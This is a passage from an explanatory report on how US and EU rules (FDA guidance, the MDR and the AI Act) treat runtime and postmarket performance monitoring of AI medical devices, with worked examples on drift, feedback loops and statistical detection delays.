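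The FDA has said a little about how it would judge a device that learns during use. In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, Paulsen (2024) told the advisory committee that for an adaptive algorithm with a change control plan, the agency would probably consider how the manufacturer monitors performance over time, and across sites if the device adapts to each hospital. Paulsen listed this alongside limits on what the algorithm may change, so monitoring would again be one of several safeguards.

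### Duties that apply to every manufacturer

Manufacturers have to follow up problems after sale even if they claim no credit for monitoring. Each of these duties has its own trigger:

| Duty | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Complaint handling | A user or patient reports a problem |
| Corrective and preventive action | The manufacturer finds an actual or potential fault |
| Adverse event reports, under 21 CFR Part 803 | A death, serious injury or malfunction that may involve the device |
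| Reports of corrections and removals, under 21 CFR Part 806 | The manufacturer fixes or withdraws a device to reduce a risk to health |

On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality system requirements in 21 CFR Part 820 with the international standard ISO 13485. The agency considers the two substantially similar, so the change probably makes little difference to monitoring. The 2025 draft still cites the old section numbers.

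The FDA assumes that every manufacturer will meet these duties, so it gives no extra credit for promising to meet them. The duties also work poorly for the gradual declines that adverse event reports fail to capture. If the alarm's sensitivity fell from 90% to 84%, it would miss 160 of every 1,000 real events instead of 100, but no one would detect the decline without counting the misses and comparing them with the number of real events.

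In its draft guidance, the FDA tries to close this gap by recommending that manufacturers generally include a performance monitoring plan in their quality system, whether or not they submit it for review. FDA guidance uses "should" for recommendations like this one. The draft uses "must" for risk management under the quality system rules and for reporting deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A manufacturer that handles complaints well but never measures its AI device's accuracy after sale would be ignoring the FDA's advice. It is less clear whether the manufacturer would also be breaking the quality system rules. That probably depends on whether its risk file identifies drift as a hazard.

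### The 2025 request for comment

The FDA has not settled what counts as good monitoring. In November 2024 it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee for help, focusing on generative AI. According to RAPS's *Generative AI*, Paulsen described the committee's task as working out what a "good or appropriate monitoring plan" would be.

In 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to evaluate the performance of AI-enabled medical devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* links this request to the 2024 meeting. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) reports the FDA's reasoning that existing evaluation methods can establish a baseline but were not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, from the US law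 firm Fenwick, notes that the earlier draft guidance came from the Biden administration. The FDA's interest in monitoring has therefore continued under a new administration, although a request for comment imposes no duties.

Hospitals want more monitoring. They argue that a model can work well in the manufacturer's study and badly on their own patients, and that they often can't see enough of the model to find out why. Critics of a broad requirement want to limit monitoring to devices that are unpredictable and could cause serious harm. Their concern about cost is reasonable, because measuring accuracy requires someone to collect and check confirmed diagnoses. Formal tracking may also add little for software that outlines an organ on a scan, since a radiologist can often see and correct a bad outline.

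But the critics' test would exclude some cases where the FDA already finds postmarket data useful. The skin cancer devices have fixed algorithms and are predictable, in that the same input gives the same result. The FDA still wants postmarket surveillance of them, partly because premarket studies include too few patients from some groups. A better test would also consider how much the premarket evidence leaves unknown and whether users would notice an error on their own.

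A final version of the draft guidance may settle some of this. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA put it among its top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. That date is a goal, not a deadline, and one of the seven final documents on the priority lists was carried over from the previous year. In a separate discussion paper in August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on monitoring generative AI devices.

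The FDA is meanwhile funding work on monitoring methods. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a US healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said the contract was to help develop a way to evaluate these devices, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable.

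## What do the EU device regulation and the AI Act require?

The EU device regulation already requires manufacturers to build protective measures into medical devices and to track the devices' performance after sale. The AI Act adds duties on logging, human oversight and monitoring, but in practice these will not bind makers of medical devices until August 2028. Neither law specifies how much a monitor lowers a device's assessed risk. Monitors matter most for devices that learn during use, because European notified bodies will certify such a device only if the manufacturer can keep it operating within the limits the manufacturer has validated.

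### Risk controls and software in the Medical Device Regulation

Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, lists general safety and performance requirements. Section 4 puts risk controls in the same order as ISO 14971. However, ISO 14971 lets manufacturers decide how much risk is acceptable, while the MDR requires them to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. A manufacturer therefore can't leave out a useful input check just because the device already meets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

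A monitor can help a manufacturer argue that the residual risk is acceptable, but a notified body can also ask why a device lacks one. The annex requires manufacturers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so leaving out a certain kind of monitor becomes harder to justify once most comparable devices have it.

Section 17 covers software. Under section 17.1, software must perform repeatably and reliably, and the manufacturer must provide some means, such as a fallback mode, of reducing the risk when a single fault occurs. The single-fault requirement clearly covers a disconnected sensor or a crashed program. It less clearly covers a wrong prediction, because a model that misses 8% of tumours may be working as designed. Wrong predictions fall more naturally under section 17.2, which requires manufacturers to follow the state of the art in risk management, verification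 and validation.

Other parts of Annex I require specific safeguards, whether or not a device uses AI. Under section 21, a device that delivers a drug or energy must have a means of preventing or indicating a dangerous amount, which comes close to requiring the dose limiter discussed earlier. Under section 18, a device that monitors a patient's clinical parameters must have alarms for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration. No comparable provision covers software that reads scans.

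### Surveillance after sale

Articles 83 to 86 of the MDR concern a device's performance across many patients. Every manufacturer must actively collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime, under a written plan with indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefits and risks. For class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, the manufacturer writes a surveillance report and updates it when necessary. For higher classes, it writes a periodic safety update report at least every two years for class IIa and every year for classes IIb and III.

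Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a questionnaire that the European association of notified bodies published jointly with its German counterpart, shows what assessors look for in an AI device's plan. Its questions cover:

- the quality criteria and thresholds at which the manufacturer will act, in particular by reassessing benefits and risks;
- how the manufacturer will check whether data in the field still match the expected data or the training data;
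- how, and how often, it will check that the reference standard is still current;
- whether it has identified possible drift, changes in the intended purpose over time and foreseeable misuse.

If pathologists redefine a disease, the reference standard changes, and a model can become less accurate even though the patients and scanners are the same.

The MDR, as written, also deals with gradual decline better than the US reporting rules. It counts deterioration in a device's performance as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Under Article 88, a manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. An alarm that misses slightly more events each month could meet that test, but the manufacturer will notice the increase only if it counts the missed events and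 has stated in advance how many to expect.

Annex I requires manufacturers to use the data from this surveillance to revise their risk estimates and, if necessary, their controls. The results can support a lower estimate or force a higher one, but having a surveillance programme does not in itself change the risk file. The evidence also has to stay current. The Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices* describes clinical evaluation as continuous and makes the manufacturer responsible for having enough evidence, for as long as the device is on the market, that the device can achieve its purpose.

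### What notified bodies say about devices that learn in the field

Under the MDR, a manufacturer needs its notified body's approval before changing a certified device if the change could affect safety or performance. The regulation gives no figure for how much a model's accuracy must change before approval is needed. According to Team-NB's questionnaire, learning generally changes a device's performance, and changes above a threshold may count as significant and require a new conformity assessment before the changed device goes on the market. The threshold is to be decided case by case.

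This rule is close to unworkable for a device that changes itself every night. The law firm Hogan Lovells attributes the difficulty to how conformity assessment developed around reproducing the same result under the same conditions. A model that learns is useful because its results may change over time.

According to the questionnaire, manufacturers have struggled to prove conformity for devices whose models update themselves in the field, and notified bodies currently do not consider such devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to ensure that the device operates safely within the scope of the validation in its technical documentation.

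The German alliance of notified bodies, IG-NB, wrote the earlier versions of this questionnaire alone. The joint version replaced them in November 2024, so the German and European bodies now share one position. It leaves out the specific requirements of the AI Act, which its editors promised to cover in a revision. The questionnaire is not law, and its editors don't claim that it is complete or mandatory. But the notified body decides whether to issue the certificate, so a manufacturer has little to gain from ignoring the questionnaire.

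The position applies to learning during use and doesn't rule out planned retraining. Manufacturers have mostly avoided the problem. *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, a paper from the German electrical engineering association VDE, notes that the AI devices reaching the European and US markets have generally used locked models.

### Could a runtime monitor be such a measure?

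Several questions in the questionnaire concern runtime monitors, though it does not list acceptable measures. Assessors may ask whether the manufacturer has set operating limits, such as dose limits, and how it keeps the system within them. They may also ask how outputs stay within the validated range and what the system does when an input fails to meet its specification. If the device tests itself, the manufacturer should explain which quality criteria the tests check, which risks they control and what happens when a test fails.

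A monitor could probably meet the condition for a device that calculates doses. Suppose the device learns how sensitive each patient is to a drug, and a fixed limiter keeps the learned value between half and twice the starting value. Before sale, the manufacturer can test the dosing algorithm at both ends of that range and at many points between them. The value will then stay within the range the manufacturer tested, whatever the device later learns. The manufacturer would also need to limit how fast the value can change, because a sudden jump from one end to the other could be dangerous even if both ends are safe.

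This approach does not work for a model that reads scans, because a limiter can't cap a category such as "tumour". The manufacturer also can't test the range of models that might result from learning, because a neural network may have millions of parameters that interact. A detector for unfamiliar scans would not reveal that the model had become worse at reading ordinary ones.

An automatic test before each update might work instead. The device would train a new model in the background, run it on a fixed set of scans with known diagnoses, and switch to it only if it passed. The test checks the model rather than an individual patient, and it makes learning during use close to planned retraining. A notified body would still have to accept the test set, the pass mark and the safeguards against a model passing through repeated attempts.

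In both cases the safeguard has to stay fixed while the model learns. If a limiter adjusted its own bounds to the patient, or the device updated its test set with its own unverified diagnoses, the safeguard would no longer hold the device to what the manufacturer validated.

### When a monitor is itself a high-risk AI system

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the official guidance, concludes that most AI devices needing a notified body are high-risk, and that high-risk status does not change their class under the MDR.

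Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For a medical device, these are usually the manufacturer and a hospital.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component can cover runtime monitors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A neural network that detects unfamiliar patients and withholds the main model's result fits this description. Such a monitor could be a high-risk system in its own right, even inside a device whose main function uses no AI.

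A limiter that applies a few rules written by engineers probably falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs. The Act favours simple monitors, as do the software safety classes in IEC 62304. A manufacturer that replaces a fixed dose cap with a learned one may get a better monitor but will have a second AI system to document and test.

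### The AI Act, article by article

| Article | Main requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Control risks in a set order, and revise the analysis with data collected after sale | Both |
| 12, logs | Record events automatically throughout the system's lifetime | Mainly the long run |
| 14, human oversight | Let people notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system safely | Mainly the single output |
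| 15, accuracy and robustness | Perform consistently, withstand faults and control feedback loops | Both |
| 26, deployers | Assign trained staff, monitor operation and suspend use if a risk appears | Both |
| 43(4), changes | Reassess after a substantial modification, with an exemption for pre-determined changes | The long run |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | The long run |

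Article 9 of the AI Act largely repeats the MDR's order of risk controls, and a runtime monitor would usually count among its "mitigation and control measures", which come after safe design. The article also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider has defined beforehand, which suits a monitor with a measurable catch rate. But it gives no method for calculating how much that catch rate lowers risk. Manufacturers can combine the risk management required by Article 9 with what they already do under device law.

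The logs required by Article 12 must help to identify situations where the system presents a risk, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Logs let an investigator reconstruct a wrong output but can't prevent it. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for some devices. If software misses a small lung tumour, doctors may not find the tumour until a year later. A hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would by then have deleted the record of what the software reported.

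Article 14 of the AI Act is the most direct provision on runtime safety, though it relies on human oversight. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to detect unexpected performance, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. The safe state depends on the device. Software that marks tumours can simply stop, whereas an insulin controller needs to switch to its fallback mode. A monitor that blocks outputs automatically can support human oversight by showing staff why it blocked them, but it doesn't replace the people overseeing the system.

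Article 15 of the AI Act requires a level of accuracy and robustness that suits the system's purpose and stays consistent throughout its life. Manufacturers may use redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, to achieve robustness. A fallback mode is therefore optional under Article 15, although Article 14 or the MDR may require one.

### Feedback loops in systems that keep learning

Article 15 also has a rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Their developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

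The intensive care alarm could create such a loop. Suppose 100 patients show an early warning sign, and 80 of them would collapse without treatment. The alarm sounds for all 100, staff treat them, and only 20 collapse. If the alarm learns from these records without accounting for treatment, it will estimate the risk from that sign at 20% instead of 80%. If it sounds only above 50%, it will stay silent for the next 100 patients with the sign, and up to 80 of them may collapse.

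A runtime monitor would probably miss this, because each patient's signals look normal for that ward. Tracking accuracy against the same records would also mislead, because successful warnings look like false alarms. The problem has to be addressed in the learning process, for example by recording treatment and excluding or adjusting for treated patients.

Team-NB covers the same problem under the name "performative prediction", in which a model's predictions change the outcomes it predicts. The questionnaire recommends that manufacturers describe the possible effects, watch for shifts in the data and, if necessary, observe a control group that the model does not affect. A control group would give the clearest answer, but testing an alarm this way would mean withholding warnings from some patients. A manufacturer could more easily justify comparing hospitals that have not yet installed the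 device with those that have.

### What hospitals and manufacturers must monitor

Article 26 of the AI Act gives hospitals duties that the MDR largely leaves to national law. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system's operation according to the instructions for use and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

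This is much weaker than a duty to measure accuracy. The hospital's monitoring follows the manufacturer's instructions, so if those only tell staff to report malfunctions, nobody at the hospital has to compare the software's results with later diagnoses. A manufacturer that needs those comparisons should request them in the instructions, and may have to offer the hospital help in making them.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer's own monitoring programme to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so that the manufacturer can evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the purpose of such monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. This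 describes performance monitoring and does not require a runtime monitor.

Manufacturers can build the monitoring programme the AI Act requires into the surveillance system they already run under the MDR. The programme mainly differs in scope, because the AI Act's requirements also cover fundamental rights, human oversight and logging. For example, a manufacturer of software that detects tumours might have to check whether radiologists still overrule the software when they should, as well as how many tumours it finds.

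### One retrained imaging device under both laws

Suppose a company develops software that marks possible tumours on chest scans, and first sells it in the EU in September 2028. Both the device regulation and the AI Act then apply. MDCG 2025-6 is a non-binding set of questions and answers on how the two laws apply together (MDCG, 2025). It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree guidance on EU device law. It abbreviates "medical device artificial intelligence" to MDAI.

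The MDR puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer needs a notified body. That requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. According to OpenRegulatory's summary of MDCG 2025-6, the manufacturer can integrate the AI Act's controls into its existing quality system, technical documentation, conformity assessment and surveillance instead of keeping two separate files, provided that it still covers both sets of requirements in full.

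At the first assessment, the company shows that the software finds 92% of tumours. The company's file includes an input check that rejects scans with slices too thick to show small tumours, and a screen on which the radiologist can dismiss any mark. Both protect the patient whose scan is being read. The file also contains a surveillance plan, under which the company will investigate if the software finds fewer than 89% of tumours, and a plan for retraining the model on scans from new equipment.

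Two years later, several hospitals buy new scanners, and sensitivity there falls to 88%. The input check does not flag the new scans, because their slices are thin enough. Surveillance detects the decline once enough confirmed diagnoses have come in. The company must reassess the benefits and risks, warn the hospitals if necessary and correct the problem. It retrains the model, and the new version finds 93% of tumours on scans from both old and new equipment.

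Under the AI Act, the company probably doesn't need a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The company included the retraining in its plan for that assessment. Article 43(4) also exempts pre-determined changes, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after sale, and a recital describes these as adapting automatically. The company's model is locked between versions, so it is safer to rely on the general definition.

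The MDR has no matching exemption, so if the notified body considers the retraining significant, the company must wait for its approval even though the AI Act would allow the release. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* that the joint guidance covers pre-determined changes, but guidance cannot remove a requirement from the MDR. VDE proposes an "anticipatory" conformity assessment, in which the notified body would assess a change control plan in advance. Until notified bodies routinely accept such plans, the AI Act's exemption will save the company less time than it appears to.

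If the new version is also meant to estimate whether each tumour is malignant, its intended purpose changes. The company would then need a new assessment under both laws, however well the software performs.

A hospital might instead retrain its own copy. RAPS notes that EU device law lets a health institution modify a device for use on multiple patients, even in a way that affects compliance, but only under certain conditions. Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. These would help the hospital decide whether the original input checks still suit its retrained model.

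### How Article 43(4) compares with the US plan

| | AI Act, Article 43(4) | US change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Devices covered | High-risk AI systems that continue to learn after sale | Devices with or without AI |
| Who reviews the planned changes | Usually a notified body, at the initial assessment | The FDA, in a marketing submission |
| What the manufacturer describes | The changes, the resulting performance, and technical solutions that keep the system compliant | The changes, the test methods, and the benefits and risks |
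| Effect of following the plan | No new assessment under the AI Act, though the MDR may still require one | No new FDA submission for those changes |
| Practical start for medical devices | August 2028 | December 2022 |

The phrase "technical solutions" comes from Annex IV of the Act, which lists what the technical documentation must contain. Runtime limits fit under this phrase, whereas the FDA's guidance covers them only in passing. The limiter on the dosing device's learned value would be a good example, because it keeps the device compliant whatever the device learns. Notified bodies set much the same condition for certifying learning devices, so one well-tested limiter might help to satisfy both that condition and the Act.

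The US rules on testing, however, are far more developed. FDA guidance covers acceptance criteria, test data and what to do when a new model fails, while Article 43(4) is a single paragraph. A European manufacturer could reasonably structure its plan as the FDA guidance does and add the technical solutions that Annex IV requires.

### When the AI Act's duties start

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules for regulated products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. An amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 August 2028. The amending regulation was signed on 8 July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July.

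The delay formally covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27). Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections and have applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a medical device high-risk will not apply until 2028. Manufacturers can therefore probably treat all the duties described here as starting together.

Missing standards were a main reason for the delay. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised) is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Manufacturers therefore have no harmonised standard under the Act for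 testing robustness or keeping logs.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before 2 August 2028 can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline could apply to devices for public hospitals, if these count as public authorities.

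This relief could discourage useful retraining. Suppose the company had first sold its tumour software in 2027. If it left the declining model alone, the software would stay outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, but retraining might count as a significant design change and make all of those rules apply. The company could argue that it had planned the retraining, but the software would never have had an initial assessment under the AI Act in which to plan it. The MDR would still require the company to deal with the decline, but it might do so by restricting the software to older scanners instead of improving the model.

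### What is law and what is only proposed

The harder political question was whether the AI Act should apply to medical devices directly. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two lists. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply to products covered by Section B, and the EU instead writes similar requirements into the law for each type of product.

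Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements. Its position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the 16 June vote that replaced the March amendments with the agreed text, which moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

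A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 could still move them. It would revise the MDR and the parallel regulation for laboratory tests. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the revision would put both regulations in Section B. The high-risk requirements would then apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, expected the overlap between device regulation and the AI Act to be settled mainly through this revision.

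| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices start on 2 August 2028 | Law |
| Medical devices stay in Section A | Law |
| The Commission specifies where device law can replace duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 | Law, with the detailed acts due by 2 August 2027 |
| The Commission publishes guidance and a template for post-market monitoring plans | Law, due by 2 September 2027 |
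| Medical devices move to Section B | Proposed in December 2025 |
| Notified bodies can accept change control plans under the MDR | Proposed in December 2025 |

The Commission's power to limit duplicate duties could affect monitors before 2028. The Commission can limit the AI Act's articles on risk management, logs, human oversight and robustness, but only where device law gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Risk management is an obvious candidate because the MDR already covers it in detail, while the rule on feedback loops is a poor candidate because the MDR has no specific counterpart. The power does not cover Articles 26 and 72, so hospitals and manufacturers would keep their monitoring duties.

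Moving medical devices to Section B would go much further, because Articles 26, 43(4) and 72 would no longer apply to them directly, and they would lose the exemption for pre-determined changes. According to RAPS, the Commission's proposal would allow notified bodies to accept product updates under predetermined change control plans, which would partly make up for this loss. For the company with the tumour software, such a plan could be more useful than Article 43(4), because it would address the approval that the MDR now requires.

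Whichever law applies, notified bodies will need people who can assess a device that learns. Notified bodies already working under the MDR can assess AI systems against the AI Act for now if their competence has been checked, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The amended Act includes a separate code, AIH 0205, for systems that "learn from their environment", and a manufacturer of such a device will need a notified body whose designation covers that code.

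## How quickly can a monitor detect that a model is failing?

Performance monitoring usually takes weeks or months to detect a fall in accuracy, and for rare diseases or small groups of patients it can take years. Part of the delay comes from counting enough errors to rule out chance. The rest comes from the diagnoses used to judge the model, which may arrive late, exist for only some patients, or change because doctors acted on the model's output. Monitors that track only a model's inputs don't have to wait for diagnoses, but they can't show whether accuracy has fallen.

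### Diagnoses that arrive late or not at all

A radiologist may confirm a brain bleed the same day, but an early cancer can go undiagnosed for years. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* cites a cancer blood test from the US company GRAIL. GRAIL's study counts a cancer as present if a doctor diagnoses it within 30 months. If the test became less accurate today, some of today's errors would not be discovered for two and a half years.

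Diagnoses can also be missing for patients whose disease the model failed to flag, which makes a fall in sensitivity harder to detect. Suppose 100 of the patients screened in a month have a disease, and the model flags 80 of them. Doctors biopsy every flagged patient but only one in ten of the others, so they find two of the 20 missed cases. The measured sensitivity is 80 out of 82, or 98%, when the real figure is 80%. If the model gets worse and flags only 60, doctors find four of the 40 missed cases. Measured sensitivity is then 60 out of 64, or 94%, so it has fallen by about four points while real sensitivity has fallen by 20.

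Statisticians call this verification bias. If doctors choose the one in ten at random, the manufacturer can correct for the bias by counting each missed case they find as ten. But doctors would then have to biopsy people whom the model has cleared, which is hard to justify when the procedure carries risks.

### When a sepsis alert changes the outcome

Treatment can make a successful alert look like a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem using TREWS, a sepsis alert that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. Doctors who received TREWS alerts were more likely to order antibiotics and ordered them sooner, so the hospital's records no longer show what would have happened under standard care. Four of the paper's six authors work at the FDA, but the paper doesn't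 represent the agency's official views.

In the illustrative figures below, early treatment prevents three-quarters of septic shock cases. Doctors treat most flagged patients while they trust the alert, but few once they stop trusting it.

| | Working alert | Failing alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Would develop shock under standard care | 40 | 20 |
| Patients treated early | 80 | 20 |
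| Shock among treated patients | 8 of 80 | 1 of 20 |
| Shock among untreated patients | 8 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Shock among all flagged patients | 16% | 17% |

The share of justified alerts has halved, from 40% to 20%, but a monitor that tracked the share of flagged patients who develop shock would miss the failure, because that share has barely changed.

Monitoring the untreated patients gives the right answer here, since the rate among them falls from 40% to 20%. Feng and colleagues show that a manufacturer can monitor these patients alone if doctors choose whom to treat using only the model's prediction and other recorded facts. If doctors also act on something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looks, the untreated patients will be healthier than the average patient with the same score. The monitor can still measure the change in risk if that gap stays constant. For example, if untreated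 patients always have a risk 10 percentage points below the average for their score, the monitor will show a fall from 30% to 10%, which is the correct size even though both levels are too low.

The gap may not stay constant if doctors change how they use the alert just as it starts to fail. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, this reduced the monitor's power (its chance of detecting the failure) by 30%. If doctors trust the model so much that they treat nearly everyone it puts at high risk, too few untreated patients remain in that group to show a change quickly, and the alarm comes much later. One remedy is to withhold the model's recommendation for some patients, chosen at random, where that is ethical.

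A follow-up paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares ways to design such a monitor. Half of its authors work at the FDA. The paper simulates a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high risk may schedule an early follow-up appointment, which can prevent the return. The monitor therefore has to estimate what would have happened to similar patients with and without the appointment.

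The paper tests three measures: how often the model's predictions are right overall, how often they are right in chosen subgroups, and whether its predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup. It tests each measure on ordinary hospital records and on patients randomly assigned to follow-up, for six procedures in total. A seventh, naive procedure does not account for the effect of the follow-up appointments. In the simulations, the model gets worse after 500 patients, and each procedure has a 10% limit on false alarms over 4,000 patients.

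The naive monitor's speed varied widely across the 12 scenarios. It was the fastest when the model got worse for everyone, partly because the appointments had made the model look less accurate before anything went wrong. In some other scenarios it was among the slowest. The check for extreme predictions was consistently the best of the methods that accounted for treatment, but its alarms are harder to interpret because the model may never have been well calibrated for some small group. Randomisation helped only when the failure affected patients who got the appointment, which doctors gave less often without it.

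These results show that two manufacturers could both promise to "monitor accuracy" yet detect the same failure at very different times. Because the results come from simulations, they don't show which method would work best in a given hospital.

### How many patients a test needs

Even with a prompt and correct diagnosis for every patient, a manufacturer needs enough cases to tell a real decline from bad luck. Suppose a model normally catches 90% of cases, and the manufacturer wants to detect a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The usual formula for a one-sided test gives the number of patients with the disease:

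n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The values 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The manufacturer would raise an alarm if the measured sensitivity among those 69 patients were below about 84%.

If 1% of patients have the disease, the manufacturer needs about 6,900 patients to find 69 cases, which takes 69 days at 100 patients a day. Smaller declines and smaller groups take much longer:

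| Decline to detect | Cases needed | Patients seen | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 6,900 | 69 |
| 90% to 87% | 670 | 67,000 | 670 |
| 90% to 80%, in a group that makes up a tenth of patients | 69 | 69,000 | 690 |

In the first case, the failing model misses about seven more patients than usual while the manufacturer collects its 69 cases. If each diagnosis takes another 30 days to confirm, the alarm comes on day 99, after about ten extra misses. A manufacturer that pools data from ten similar hospitals could cut the 69 days of collection to about a week if the decline affects all of them. Pooling would not shorten the 30-day wait for confirmation, and it could hide a problem confined to one hospital.

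### Testing repeatedly without too many false alarms

A manufacturer that tests once has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it runs 12 independent monthly tests at that level and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm over the year is much higher:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 12 tests, so that each has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. But then each test needs about 128 cases instead of 69 to keep the same chance of detecting the decline, and the example hospital sees only about 30 cases a month.

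Sequential tests make better use of the data because they don't start afresh each month. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In one version for this example, a running score rises by 0.69 each time the model misses a case and falls by 0.12 each time it catches one, but never drops below zero. At 90% sensitivity, the falls outweigh the rises, so the score tends to stay low. If sensitivity drops to 80%, the score climbs until it crosses a limit and raises an alarm. The manufacturer chooses the limit to give an acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

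The CUSUM in the sepsis paper by Feng and colleagues has a limit that changes over time. The manufacturer sets a total allowance for false alarms and decides in advance how quickly to use it, for example 2.5% a year for four years. It then simulates outcomes as if the model had not changed and sets the limit so that false alarms stay within the allowance. The method needs a period of reliable data at the start. When that period was too short in the paper's simulations, false alarms exceeded the allowance.

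The paper also applies the method to real records from a San Francisco hospital, where a model predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Feng and colleagues trained the model on data up to May 2019, locked it, and simulated monitoring from mid-December 2019 with a 20% false-alarm limit. The chart suggests that the change began in May 2020, but the alarm came about half a year later, in late 2020, even though doctors learn soon after surgery whether a patient is sick. Possible causes of the change include a new policy on anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, so the hospital would still have had to investigate after the alarm.

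Large programmes may also track dozens of measures and subgroups at once, which makes false alarms more likely. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point to methods that control the expected share of alarms that are false, even as new tests are added. They also recommend that manufacturers choose a tolerance, the largest loss of accuracy that would not matter clinically, and test whether the decline exceeds it. Otherwise, a manufacturer with enough data will eventually get alarms about differences too small to affect patients.

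### Inputs, outputs and accuracy

Because diagnoses are slow, many monitoring programmes also track what goes into the model and what comes out.

| What the manufacturer tracks | Needs diagnoses? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as age or image brightness | No | Can reveal a new scanner or patient group within days | Many changes are harmless |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | No | Focuses on changes that affect the model's results | A rise may simply mean more illness |
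| Accuracy | Yes | Measures errors directly | Slow, and biased if diagnoses are selective |

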